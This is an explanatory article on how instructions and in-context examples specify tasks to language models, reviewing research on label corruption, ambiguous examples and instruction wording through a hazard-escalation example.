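# How instructions and in-context examples specify what a language model should do, and how the result is checked

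## Two ways to tell a language model what to do

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to translate, summarise, write code and sort incoming mail, usually without anyone writing a separate program for the job. Instead, the user specifies the job in the model's input, either by describing it in words or by giving a few completed examples for the model to continue. A description and a set of examples can specify the same job, but they give the model different information about it, and the model can make mistakes with either.

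The input to a model is a *prompt*. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on prompting, defines a prompt as any input that guides a generative model's output, including photographs and recordings. It lists the usual parts of a text prompt, including a directive (a question or a command), examples, requests about format or style, and background such as the name and position of the person who will sign an email. Instructions and in-context examples are the main ways to specify a task. An *instruction* is text in the prompt that describes what the model should do. An *in-context example* is an input with its desired output, placed in the prompt to show the task.

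### From predicting text to doing a task

It is not obvious why either method should work, because developers train language models to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. A model with only this training is called a *base model*, and all it does is continue text.

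A base model can still perform tasks, because some texts have only one sensible continuation. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, the most likely continuation is the missing French word. The continuation of a bare request is less certain. A question on the web often comes just before its answer, but on an exam paper it comes just before the next question, and the model could reasonably predict either. Public assistants have been trained further, including by *instruction tuning* on many tasks, each stated as an instruction with a desired response.

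*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. It changes the model's weights. When Brown and colleagues (2020) presented OpenAI's model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, developers normally built a working system by fine-tuning a general model for one task on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues pointed out that people, by contrast, can generally do a new language task from a few examples or simple instructions. They wanted to know how well a large model could do under the same conditions, without changing its weights.

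### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

Adapting to a task from the prompt alone, without further training, is called *in-context learning*. The model's weights don't change, so if the next prompt leaves out the instruction and the examples, the model responds as if it had never had them.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings, which differ in the number of examples, or "shots", in the prompt.

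- **Zero-shot:** the prompt has an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- **One-shot:** the prompt has one example.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt has as many examples as fit into the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. For GPT-3 that was typically 10 to 100.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" illustrates the settings with translation. The zero-shot prompt is the line "Translate English to French:" followed by the line "cheese =>", and the model has to supply the French word. The one-shot prompt inserts a solved example, "sea otter => loutre de mer", between those two lines. The few-shot prompt adds two more examples, for "peppermint" and "plush giraffe". Fine-tuning could use the same pairs, but to change the model's weights.

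The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still explains zero-, one- and few-shot learning in this way, and describes the examples in a few-shot prompt as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. But some of the vocabulary remains unsettled, which can confuse people new to the research.

The term "few-shot" refers only to the number of examples in a prompt. Every prompt in the translation illustration opens with an instruction, but in their experiments Brown and colleagues included a written task description in the few-shot prompts for only some tasks. Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether a score came from examples alone or from examples plus an instruction, which matters a good deal to anyone comparing the two.

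Schulhoff and colleagues point out that the GPT-3 paper uses "in-context learning" in both a wide and a narrow sense. The wide sense covers a model adapting to an instruction, to examples, or to both, while the narrow sense covers only the few-shot setting. The wide sense is more useful here because it includes both ways to tell a model what to do.

The word "learning" is also questionable. A prompt that asks for French may teach the model nothing and only select an ability it already has from training. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word misleading, because in-context learning can be just task specification.

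Many researchers call in-context examples "demonstrations", but researchers who train models use the same word for their training data. Separate names help avoid confusion. An *in-context example* is a solved case in the prompt and does not change the model's weights. A *training demonstration* is an example of desired behaviour that a developer uses to change the weights.

### One task, posed both ways

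In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) present a small task in both forms. One prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, then gives Egypt followed by a blank. The other gives the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", then Egypt followed by a blank. The prompts share only the final query, but the expected answer to both is Cairo.

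The list, however, doesn't include the word "capital". Tokyo, Santiago, Paris and Cairo are also the largest cities in their countries, so the list fits the task "name the largest city" equally well. A query about Turkey would distinguish the two tasks, since the capital is Ankara and the largest city is Istanbul. The sentence specifies the capital but not the form of the answer, so a model could follow it by replying with one word or with a paragraph on Egyptian history. Brown and colleagues give the similar example of a request for a table of world records, which leaves a person unsure what the table should look like and what belongs in it.

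Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) observe in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that most of the text in real prompts consists of standing instructions from the developer, requests from the user, files that explain a procedure, and earlier turns of the conversation, and that most of this text describes a task without showing an example of it. They expect prompts to rely even more on description as models take on longer jobs, because a worked example of a days-long job takes a lot of work to produce. They also note that an instruction can describe the wrong task, for instance because it is out of date or was written for another purpose.

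### A company that wants hazards escalated

Capital cities are a convenient toy example because everyone knows the right answers. That is seldom true of work inside an organisation, so a slightly more complex example shows the problems better.

Suppose a company that sells household goods wants a language model to mark customer messages "escalate" when they report a safety hazard, so that staff see them quickly. The company shows the model the task by writing a prompt with three labelled examples. In the first, a customer reports that a charger threw sparks and asks for a refund, and the label is "escalate". In the second, a customer reports that a kettle handle came off while they were pouring boiling water and asks for a refund, and the label is again "escalate". In the third, a customer asks which colours a lamp comes in, and the label is "do not escalate".

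The person who wrote these examples meant them to show that hazards should be escalated. But both escalated messages also ask for a refund, and the unescalated one neither reports a hazard nor asks for a refund. The three labels are therefore consistent with both "escalate if the message reports a hazard" and "escalate if the message asks for a refund".

| Kind of message | Rule "hazard" | Rule "refund" |
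|---|---|---|
| Reports a hazard and asks for a refund | escalate | escalate |
| Does neither | do not escalate | do not escalate |
| Asks for a refund, reports no hazard | do not escalate | escalate |
| Reports a hazard, asks for no refund | escalate | do not escalate |

The prompt has examples only of the kinds of message in the top two rows. Each of the other two rows could go either way, so four rules fit the examples even if hazards and refunds are the only features that count: escalate hazards, escalate refund requests, escalate messages that have both, or escalate messages that have at least one. The hazard and refund rules give different results when a customer wants a refund because a toaster is the wrong colour. The refund rule sends that message to a busy employee for no reason. It does worse in the bottom row, where it fails to escalate a message from a customer who writes that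 a heater is smoking and asks only how to switch it off.

The company could instead have described the task by telling the model to mark a message "escalate" if it reports a safety hazard. That instruction is enough to classify the message about the toaster, but it doesn't define a hazard. A loose cap on a bottle of descaler or a warning label that has peeled off might be one, and two of the company's employees could well disagree about both.

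### Intention, prompt, inference, behaviour

When the toaster message ends up in the wrong pile, it is tempting to say that the model misunderstood. That may be right, but it runs together four things that can come apart:

1. what the company intends, which is that hazard reports reach a person;
2. what the prompt conveys, which is the set of tasks that fit its words and examples;
3. what task the model infers from the prompt;
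4. what the model does in use, message by message.

Any step from one of these to the next can fail while the others work. The three-example prompt fails between intention and prompt because the company knows what it wants but its examples don't specify it. A clear instruction can still fail between prompt and inference, as when the company asks for safety hazards and the model interprets this to include every angry complaint. A model can also infer the right task but perform it badly. It may miss a hazard that the customer describes indirectly ("the plug gets so warm I can smell it"), or it may use the label "urgent", which the company's software doesn't recognise.

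Sometimes nobody has fully decided what the model should do, as in the descaler example. The prompt can't convey a right answer until somebody does.

These faults have different remedies. Two more examples would settle the open rows of the company's table: a refund request with no hazard, labelled "do not escalate", and a hazard report with no refund request, labelled "escalate". They wouldn't help a model that already applies the hazard rule but overlooks oddly worded hazards. That fault requires a better model or an easier task.

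Only the model's behaviour can be observed directly. Anyone can read the prompt, but its text doesn't show the range of tasks that fit it, and the person who wrote it is badly placed to see that range because they already know which task they meant. The task the model inferred is even harder to observe. Davidson and colleagues use the term *task representation* for the information inside a network that produces the right mapping from inputs to outputs, as distinct from any single answer. Researchers can look for this information in a model's internal activity, but a company that rents access to a model over the internet usually cannot. The model also may not hold anything as tidy as a rule. "The model inferred the refund rule" may only mean that its labels match those it would give if it had inferred the rule.

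So the company has to infer the model's rule from its behaviour, which can be ambiguous in the same way as the prompt. Suppose that in the first week every customer who reports a hazard also asks for a refund, and nobody else does. The hazard rule and the refund rule then produce identical labels all week, so even a perfect record gives no evidence of which one the model is following. The model may also follow the hazard rule despite the poor examples, perhaps because the word "escalate" often appears alongside danger in its training text. In that case, nobody notices the fault in the prompt until the company moves to a different model.

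*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out an older, similar scheme. It separates the *ideal specification* (what the designer wants), the *design specification* (the stand-in for it that the designer builds into the system) and the *revealed specification* (what the system actually does). In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything, and builds in a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The scheme has no separate category for the task that the system infers. That may matter little for a formula, but words and examples have to be interpreted, and without that category, misunderstanding the task and carrying it out badly look like the same failure.

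### The same choice in training

Developers face the same choice between describing and showing when they train a model's general behaviour. They can show the behaviour with training demonstrations, such as thousands of customer messages with the right labels, or conversations in which an assistant responds as they would like. Some developers now also describe it in a *behaviour specification*, a document that states how the model should behave, and use that document in training.

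Showing a model what to do during training spares the designer from having to express a complicated wish as a formula. Rudner and Toner mention a robot that watches a person do a household chore, and a car that imitates human drivers. They add that the method is limited to what people can demonstrate. Like the company's three examples, demonstrations can also convey something the designer didn't intend. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants, trained on the résumés of people it had hired before. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the model learned to favor people who resembled earlier hires, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project took several months to discover this, and it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

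The four-way distinction also applies to training, with training data in place of the prompt, but mistakes are harder to undo. The household-goods company can rewrite its three examples in a minute, and the old ones no longer have any effect. A rule learned in training is stored in the model's weights and remains present in every later conversation, including those for which the developer never wrote an example.

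## What in-context examples tell a model

The household-goods company wrote its three examples to show which messages staff should see quickly, but a model can also learn other things from them. The labels show that an answer is either "escalate" or "do not escalate", not "urgent" or a polite reply to the customer. The messages show what sort of text to expect, here short complaints and questions about household products. The layout shows that one label follows each message. Only the pairing of particular messages with particular labels gives information about how to choose between the labels.

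In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much each of these four parts contributes: the label space, the distribution of the input text, the format and the input-label mapping. They did this by corrupting each part and measuring the change in the model's score. Their best-known finding is that the mapping contributed very little, even though it seems to be the whole point of giving examples.

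### Random labels

The main experiment compared a prompt with no examples, a prompt with 16 correctly labelled examples, and a prompt with the same 16 inputs but labels drawn at random from the task's possible answers, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". When a task has two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance. But as a set they give no evidence about which inputs go with which label, so a model that relied on the pairings would do no better than chance.

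Min and colleagues used 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks (such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech) and 10 for multiple choice. Their 12 "models" are six language models, each used with two methods. The six range from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters (individual weights), to GPT-3, with about 175 billion. The *direct* method picks the label that the model gives the highest probability after the input, while the *channel* method picks the label after which the model gives the input the highest probability.

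Models generally perform better with correctly labeled examples than with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, models usually scored higher than they did without examples. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement from examples on multiple-choice tasks when all the labels were wrong, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

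Four examples clearly improved scores compared with none, but scores barely rose beyond eight. Min and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough to show the labels, the kind of input and the format, and that more mainly help with the mapping from inputs to labels, which the models hardly used.

They then corrupted the other three parts and tested GPT-J and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further to use in-context examples.

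| Part of the examples | What Min and colleagues put in its place | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Random labels from the task's own set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Kind of input | Random sentences from an unrelated collection of text | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Possible outputs | Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
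| Format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About the same as no examples, or worse |

Random words probably don't hurt the channel method because it never has to produce a label. The result in the last row has also appeared with a newer model. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabeled examples than with no examples.

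Keeping the layout of the examples preserved much of their benefit. MetaICL with the direct method retained 95% of the benefit on classification tasks when its prompt contained random sentences with randomly assigned labels. This case is extreme, because MetaICL's extra training seems to have taught it to rely on layout, but it shows that examples can sometimes help while containing little information about the task.

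Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. The models used links already present from training, such as the one between a happy review and the word "positive", so in-context examples may fail on a task whose link the model doesn't already have. The company's task is partly of this kind, because the training of any large model covers the idea of a safety hazard but not this company's decision about loose caps on descaler.

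### When correct labels matter

An average over 26 datasets can hide a lot. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets one by one, and found a hate-speech dataset on which GPT-J scored about 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. To put a number on such differences they fitted a straight line to each set of results:

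accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of labels that are correct)

They call the slope β₁ the *sensitivity*. Across all 17 datasets it was about 0.31, so reducing the share of correct labels from all to half would lower the score by about 15 points. For individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

Yoo and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the benefit of examples comes from having the right labels. Their measure is a ratio:

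(score with correct labels − score with random labels) ÷ (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

Suppose a model scores 50 with no examples, 65 with random labels and 70 with correct ones. Correct labels add 5 of the 20 points gained, a ratio of one quarter, and the other parts of the examples add the remaining 15. The ratio varied across datasets about as widely as the sensitivity did.

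Min and colleagues saw so little of this partly because half of their set-ups used the channel method, which Yoo and colleagues found less sensitive to wrong labels. Sensitivity was also lowest on tasks that the models could barely do. A model that is close to guessing with correct labels can't get much worse with wrong ones, and Min and colleagues note that three of their direct set-ups were no better than guessing on many classification datasets. The average loss may therefore have been small partly because the examples weren't helping on some tasks anyway.

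Sensitivity rose with the number of examples. It fell when the prompt also described the task in more detail, presumably because the model then had another source of information about the task.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offered a way to reconcile these results. They distinguish *task recognition*, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the examples and performs it as training taught it to, from *task learning*, in which the model picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. A model capable only of recognition would satisfy this equation:

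p(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The left side is the probability that the model gives label y to a new input x_test after seeing example inputs xᵢ paired with labels yᵢ. The right side has the same inputs and labels but leaves out which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the example inputs doesn't change the probability.

Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities separately by comparing ordinary correct labels with random labels and abstract ones. With random labels, a model can only recognize the task. With abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, it has to learn the task, because the researchers reassigned the labels for every prompt and removed all wording that hinted at the task. If "1" follows positive reviews and "0" follows negative ones, the model can work out what "1" means only from those pairs.

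The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about 10 points when given eight examples, and neither larger models nor more examples improved scores much. With abstract labels, scores rose with both model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, while the largest, given 32 examples, did far better. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with real labels.

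So the mapping from inputs to labels matters more as models grow. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used 16 examples and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, where the difference between correct and random labels is still small. The effect of scale also depends on the task. Performance with abstract labels improved much less with scale on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment.

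Task recognition and task learning are harder to separate than the experiment suggests. A model that gives "1" to happy reviews may have recognised an old task and learned only a new name for the answer, and Pan and colleagues accept that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. However, there is some evidence that the two abilities use different parts of the model. *Attention heads* are components of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence its processing of the current one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two abilities to different heads. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend more to the new input. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete while a model is learning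 to predict text, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### Flipped labels

Abstract labels don't contradict anything the model has already learned. A harder test is to flip the labels, so that every happy review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unhappy one "positive". Unlike random labels, flipped labels follow a consistent rule, but that rule reverses what the words mean.

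In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that perfectly followed fully flipped examples would score 0%, and one that ignored them would score the same as before. Small models nearly ignored the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed them.

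The original GPT-3 model, despite its 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing. Pan and colleagues had found that the same model could use arbitrary numbers as labels about as well as real ones. Models evidently learn a meaning for an arbitrary label more easily than they learn to reverse the meaning of a familiar one. If a company labels its most urgent tickets "closed", a model is likely to make more mistakes with them than if the label were "queue 7".

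Wei and colleagues also tested meaningless labels ("foo" and "bar") and, like Pan and colleagues, found that larger models did better. They then compared Google's PaLM models with the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. The tuned models were better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, and the smallest scored 9.6 points higher than its untuned counterpart. But they were worse at following flipped labels. When all the examples were flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below guessing. Instruction tuning apparently strengthened the ordinary meanings of the labels more than it strengthened learning from the pairs. This can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 did follow flipped labels.

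### How far the old results hold

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the claim that correct labels hardly matter has not held up well. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reported that flipping the labels usually made predictions significantly worse when the model could already do the task. *Learn to Select* (2025) found large effects from both reversed and arbitrary labels. Reversal hurt sentiment classification more than the subtler task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) extended label flipping to models whose internal design differs from that of the transformers behind most language models, and all of them learned the flipped tasks to some degree.

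Examples still don't easily override the ordinary meanings of labels. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needs substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the flipped label in 51.6% and 52.6% of cases on two sentiment datasets, about the rate expected by chance.

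The clearest recent evidence for the mapping comes from *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Open models sorted political texts into categories, and each prompt included as examples the labelled texts most similar to the new one. With 20 such examples, a Mistral model's score for sorting reports of political violence in Pakistan rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of examples worked largely through their labels. A procedure with no language model, which takes the most common label among the retrieved examples, achieved 74 to 93% of the improvement on the two tasks where retrieval helped most. When the researchers kept the texts but changed their labels, the model's predictions moved towards the new labels.

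Later work gives much more support to the finding that a model learns from examples which outputs are possible. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight short descriptions, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models answered "dog" in at most 12% of cases, compared with 51 to 86% when the prompt balanced the two labels. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% of the time when all eight were. Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

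Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. Eight "cat" labels also fit the task "always answer cat", and on that reading the models answered correctly. Either way, if the company collected only hazard reports as examples, because those are the messages it cares about, the model might mark everything "escalate". In one instruction-tuned model, the effect was smaller when Liu used the chat layout the model was trained on, but a gap of 18 points remained.

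Liu tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Mishra and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion. The trends with size suggest that the largest commercial models of 2026 would use the mapping at least as much. That is an extrapolation, however, and long step-by-step reasoning before an answer could make models use the mapping more or less.

### Examples that fit two rules

Even a model that pays close attention to the mapping needs examples that show which mapping is intended. The company's examples don't, because both escalated messages report a hazard and ask for a refund, so either could be the reason for escalating. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately built many prompts with this ambiguity to find out which rule a model follows.

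In one of them, every text labelled "1" is a positive review of a film and every text labelled "0" is a negative review of a restaurant, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. Si and colleagues then tested the model only on texts where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. If the model labels a positive restaurant review "1", it is using sentiment, and if it answers "0", it is using subject. The model's accuracy on a rule is the share of its answers that agree with that rule. With two rules and two labels, the accuracies add up to 100%, and a model with no preference scores 50% on each.

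Si and colleagues used four kinds of task: sentiment, toxicity, inference between sentences, and yes-or-no questions. They paired each task's standard feature with a series of alternatives, such as the length of the text, its final punctuation mark or the presence of the word "food". Each prompt had 16 examples, and each test had 1,200 texts. They ran every test on both the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002.

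The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 both strongly favoured sentiment over its rivals, and neither had a clear preference on toxicity. On the tasks with pairs of texts, GPT-3 tended towards the rival feature and text-davinci-002 towards the standard one. In one inference test, the label could depend either on whether the second sentence followed from the first or on whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. Given the same 16 examples, GPT-3 went by the source of the text 87.9% of the time and text-davinci-002 only 28.7% of the time, so the examples specified different tasks to the two models.

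The researchers then tried four ways to steer the models towards a chosen feature. They replaced "0" and "1" with words that named the feature (such as "short" and "long"), added an instruction that described it, added an explanation after each example, or changed half of the examples so they fitted only the intended rule. The table gives the average accuracy on the intended feature without these methods, and the change in percentage points from each. The averages for the standard feature leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

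| | GPT-3, standard feature | text-davinci-002, standard feature | GPT-3, rival feature | text-davinci-002, rival feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples changed | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

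An instruction had almost no effect on the original GPT-3, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. It raised text-davinci-002's use of the intended feature by 24.2 points, from 30.5% of cases to only about 55%. Eight examples that ruled out the wrong answer did slightly worse. On inference tasks, the instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of the government-or-fiction feature by 42 points but lowered its use of word overlap between the sentences by 3.8 points. No method easily steered models towards features that have little to do with meaning, such as length and overlap. When sentiment competed with punctuation, text-davinci-002 kept using sentiment even when instructions and clarifying examples pointed to punctuation.

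These are preferences of two old models, and a current one may well have others, but the same method can test for them. The company could collect 100 messages that ask for a refund but report no hazard, and 100 that report a hazard but ask for no refund, and run them all through the three-example prompt.

| Rule the model follows | Refund-only messages escalated | Hazard-only messages escalated | Agreement with the hazard rule |
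|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Refund | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The last two rows show why the company should count the two groups separately. A score of 50% could mean that the model is guessing, that it escalates only messages with both features, or that it escalates messages with either one. These behaviors have very different consequences for the customer with the smoking heater. The even scores that Si and colleagues found on toxicity might likewise result from a combined rule.

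If the test reveals the refund rule, the company has the same four remedies. For example, it could ask for the labels "hazard" and "no hazard" and translate them into "escalate" afterwards, or add a line to each example saying that the charger threw sparks. Adding more examples won't help if hazard reports and refund requests always occur together in them, as they did in the company's first week.

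### Examples that contradict one another

Real collections of examples also contain mistakes. One of the eight labels in the company's prompt might be wrong, for instance. The results with random labels suggest that this should hardly matter, and for a familiar task it may not. But in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found that a single bad example greatly reduced performance on tasks that a model can do only by learning from the prompt.

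In one task, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which. A prompt might show that 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and ask for 6 ? 3. Three of these examples fit addition, but 7 ? 2 = 5 fits only subtraction. In the other task, an invented word such as "zandolex" means "purple" in three examples and "blue" in one, and the model has to say what colour a new zandolex thing is. Without examples, four open models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters got 32 to 42% of the arithmetic questions right, roughly what guessing among three operations would give, and almost none of the invented-word questions. With four consistent examples, they scored between 82 and 99%.

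One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt had eight examples, seven of them correct. The models often followed the bad example. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen models were affected even with their step-by-step reasoning mode switched on.

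The prompt may account for some of this. It contains no warning that an example could be wrong, and no single operation fits all four examples, so the model has to infer that it should use the operation that fits most of them. But most people would answer 9 to the question above, and prompts in working systems seldom contain such a warning either.

The same error also did more harm in some positions than in others, although each example was equally good evidence. A person who puts a doubtful example in a prompt therefore affects the inferred rule both by including the example and by choosing its position.

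Jiao and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect each operation. A model processes text in a series of layers. With one bad example in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operation from the early and middle layers onwards. The researchers also converted the activity at each layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there, and found that a definite answer formed only in the late layers. In one model's last layer, the correct operation had a probability of 0.53 with clean examples and the corrupted one had none. After a single corruption, the figures were 0.39 and 0.22, so the model still gave some probability to the operation that fewer examples supported.

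They traced part of the failure to two groups of attention heads. Heads in the early and middle layers give too much weight to certain positions and are highly sensitive to errors there. Heads in the late layers reduce the model's support for the correct rule once a conflicting example appears. Switching off five to ten of these heads improved performance on corrupted prompts by up to 11% relative to the unaltered model, while switching off random heads made it worse. Most of the gains were much smaller, and none reached 2% for Qwen3-4B. For now, the company would do better to check its labels.

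## What a written instruction tells a model

An instruction can name the feature that matters, which examples can only suggest. "Escalate a message if it reports a safety hazard" excludes the refund rule. It also covers a message from a customer whose heater is smoking, even though none of the company's examples resembles it.

Exceptions are also easier to state than to show. Suppose that messages about hazards in recalled products go to a separate team. A written instruction needs only one extra clause to cover this. To show it with examples, the company would need pairs of messages that differ only in whether the product is on the recall list, and the model would have to pick up on the difference. Prohibitions are even harder to show. If the model also wrote replies to customers and none of the sample replies promised a refund, the reason could be that the company forbids such promises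 or that nobody in the sample asked for one.

How much of this an instruction achieves depends on its wording. The company might write a vague version:

> Escalate serious safety issues.

Or it might write a more precise one:

> Mark a message "escalate" if the customer reports that one of our products has caused, or could cause, a fire, an electric shock, a burn, a cut or a poisoning. Do this even if the customer does not complain or ask for help. Do not escalate a message only because the customer is angry or wants a refund. Reply with "escalate" or "do not escalate" and nothing else.

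| Message | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| "My heater is smoking. How do I switch it off?" | escalate | escalate |
| "You have sent the wrong lamp three times and I am furious." | probably do not escalate | do not escalate |
| "The cap on the descaler was loose when it arrived." | unclear | escalate |
| "The outside of the kettle gets hot." | unclear | unclear |

The precise wording settles the descaler message, but only because somebody at the company decided that a risk of poisoning counts. It doesn't settle the kettle message, because any kettle could burn someone and "could cause" sets no threshold for how likely the burn has to be. The company could add "beyond the risk in normal use", but people can also disagree about what normal use is.

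The vague wording also sets an unclear threshold with the word "serious", and it doesn't specify a format. Both versions omit requirements that might matter, such as what to do about a hazard that a colleague has already dealt with. Such gaps are found outside prompts too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language.

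### Relevant, irrelevant and misleading instructions

The difference between the two wordings matters only if a model responds to what they mean, and there was good reason to doubt that early models did. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this on natural language inference in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories. Each template combines the two sentences in a question with some added text.

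| Category | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | None |

The correct answer depended only on whether the second sentence follows from the first, regardless of the added text. A model that followed a misleading template would therefore score badly.

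Most of the models learned from 4 to 256 training demonstrations written with the template, while GPT-3 had 16 in-context examples and no further training. In this setting, irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones for every model. Misleading templates lowered some models' scores, but in no consistent pattern. Training demonstrations already show a model the task, though, so the added text may have provided little extra information.

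The zero-shot results avoid that problem. Without examples, only the T0 models, which are instruction-tuned, did much better than guessing. T0++, the version tuned on the most datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other category. Yet it scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the instructive templates. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar template would have always answered yes and scored 52.7%.

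A good score with a correct instruction was therefore weak evidence that a model had followed it. Webson and Pavlick argue that the models weren't ignoring the added text, because the models generally did far worse without it. Their comparison with human readers is less convincing. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when the added text was a complaint about Middle English inflections, but a person who saw two related sentences and had to answer "yes" or "no" might well guess the task.

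The words a model had to answer with mattered more than the instruction. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered the accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, by 22 points after 32 demonstrations. One T0 model learned substantially faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a correct instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

Later models respond far more to what an instruction means. Si and colleagues found that instructions steered text-davinci-002 but hardly affected the original GPT-3. Yang, Shi and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) that two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt.

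The effect of answer words has lasted longer, at least in some open models. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2026) gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions and changed only the labels of the options. The prompt told the model to reply with just the label. Average accuracy was 63% when the labels were numbers, 42% when they were letters and 33% when they were Roman numerals. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 81% with numbers to 8% with Roman numerals. Removing the instruction lowered average accuracy by only 2 to 11 points, depending on the labels.

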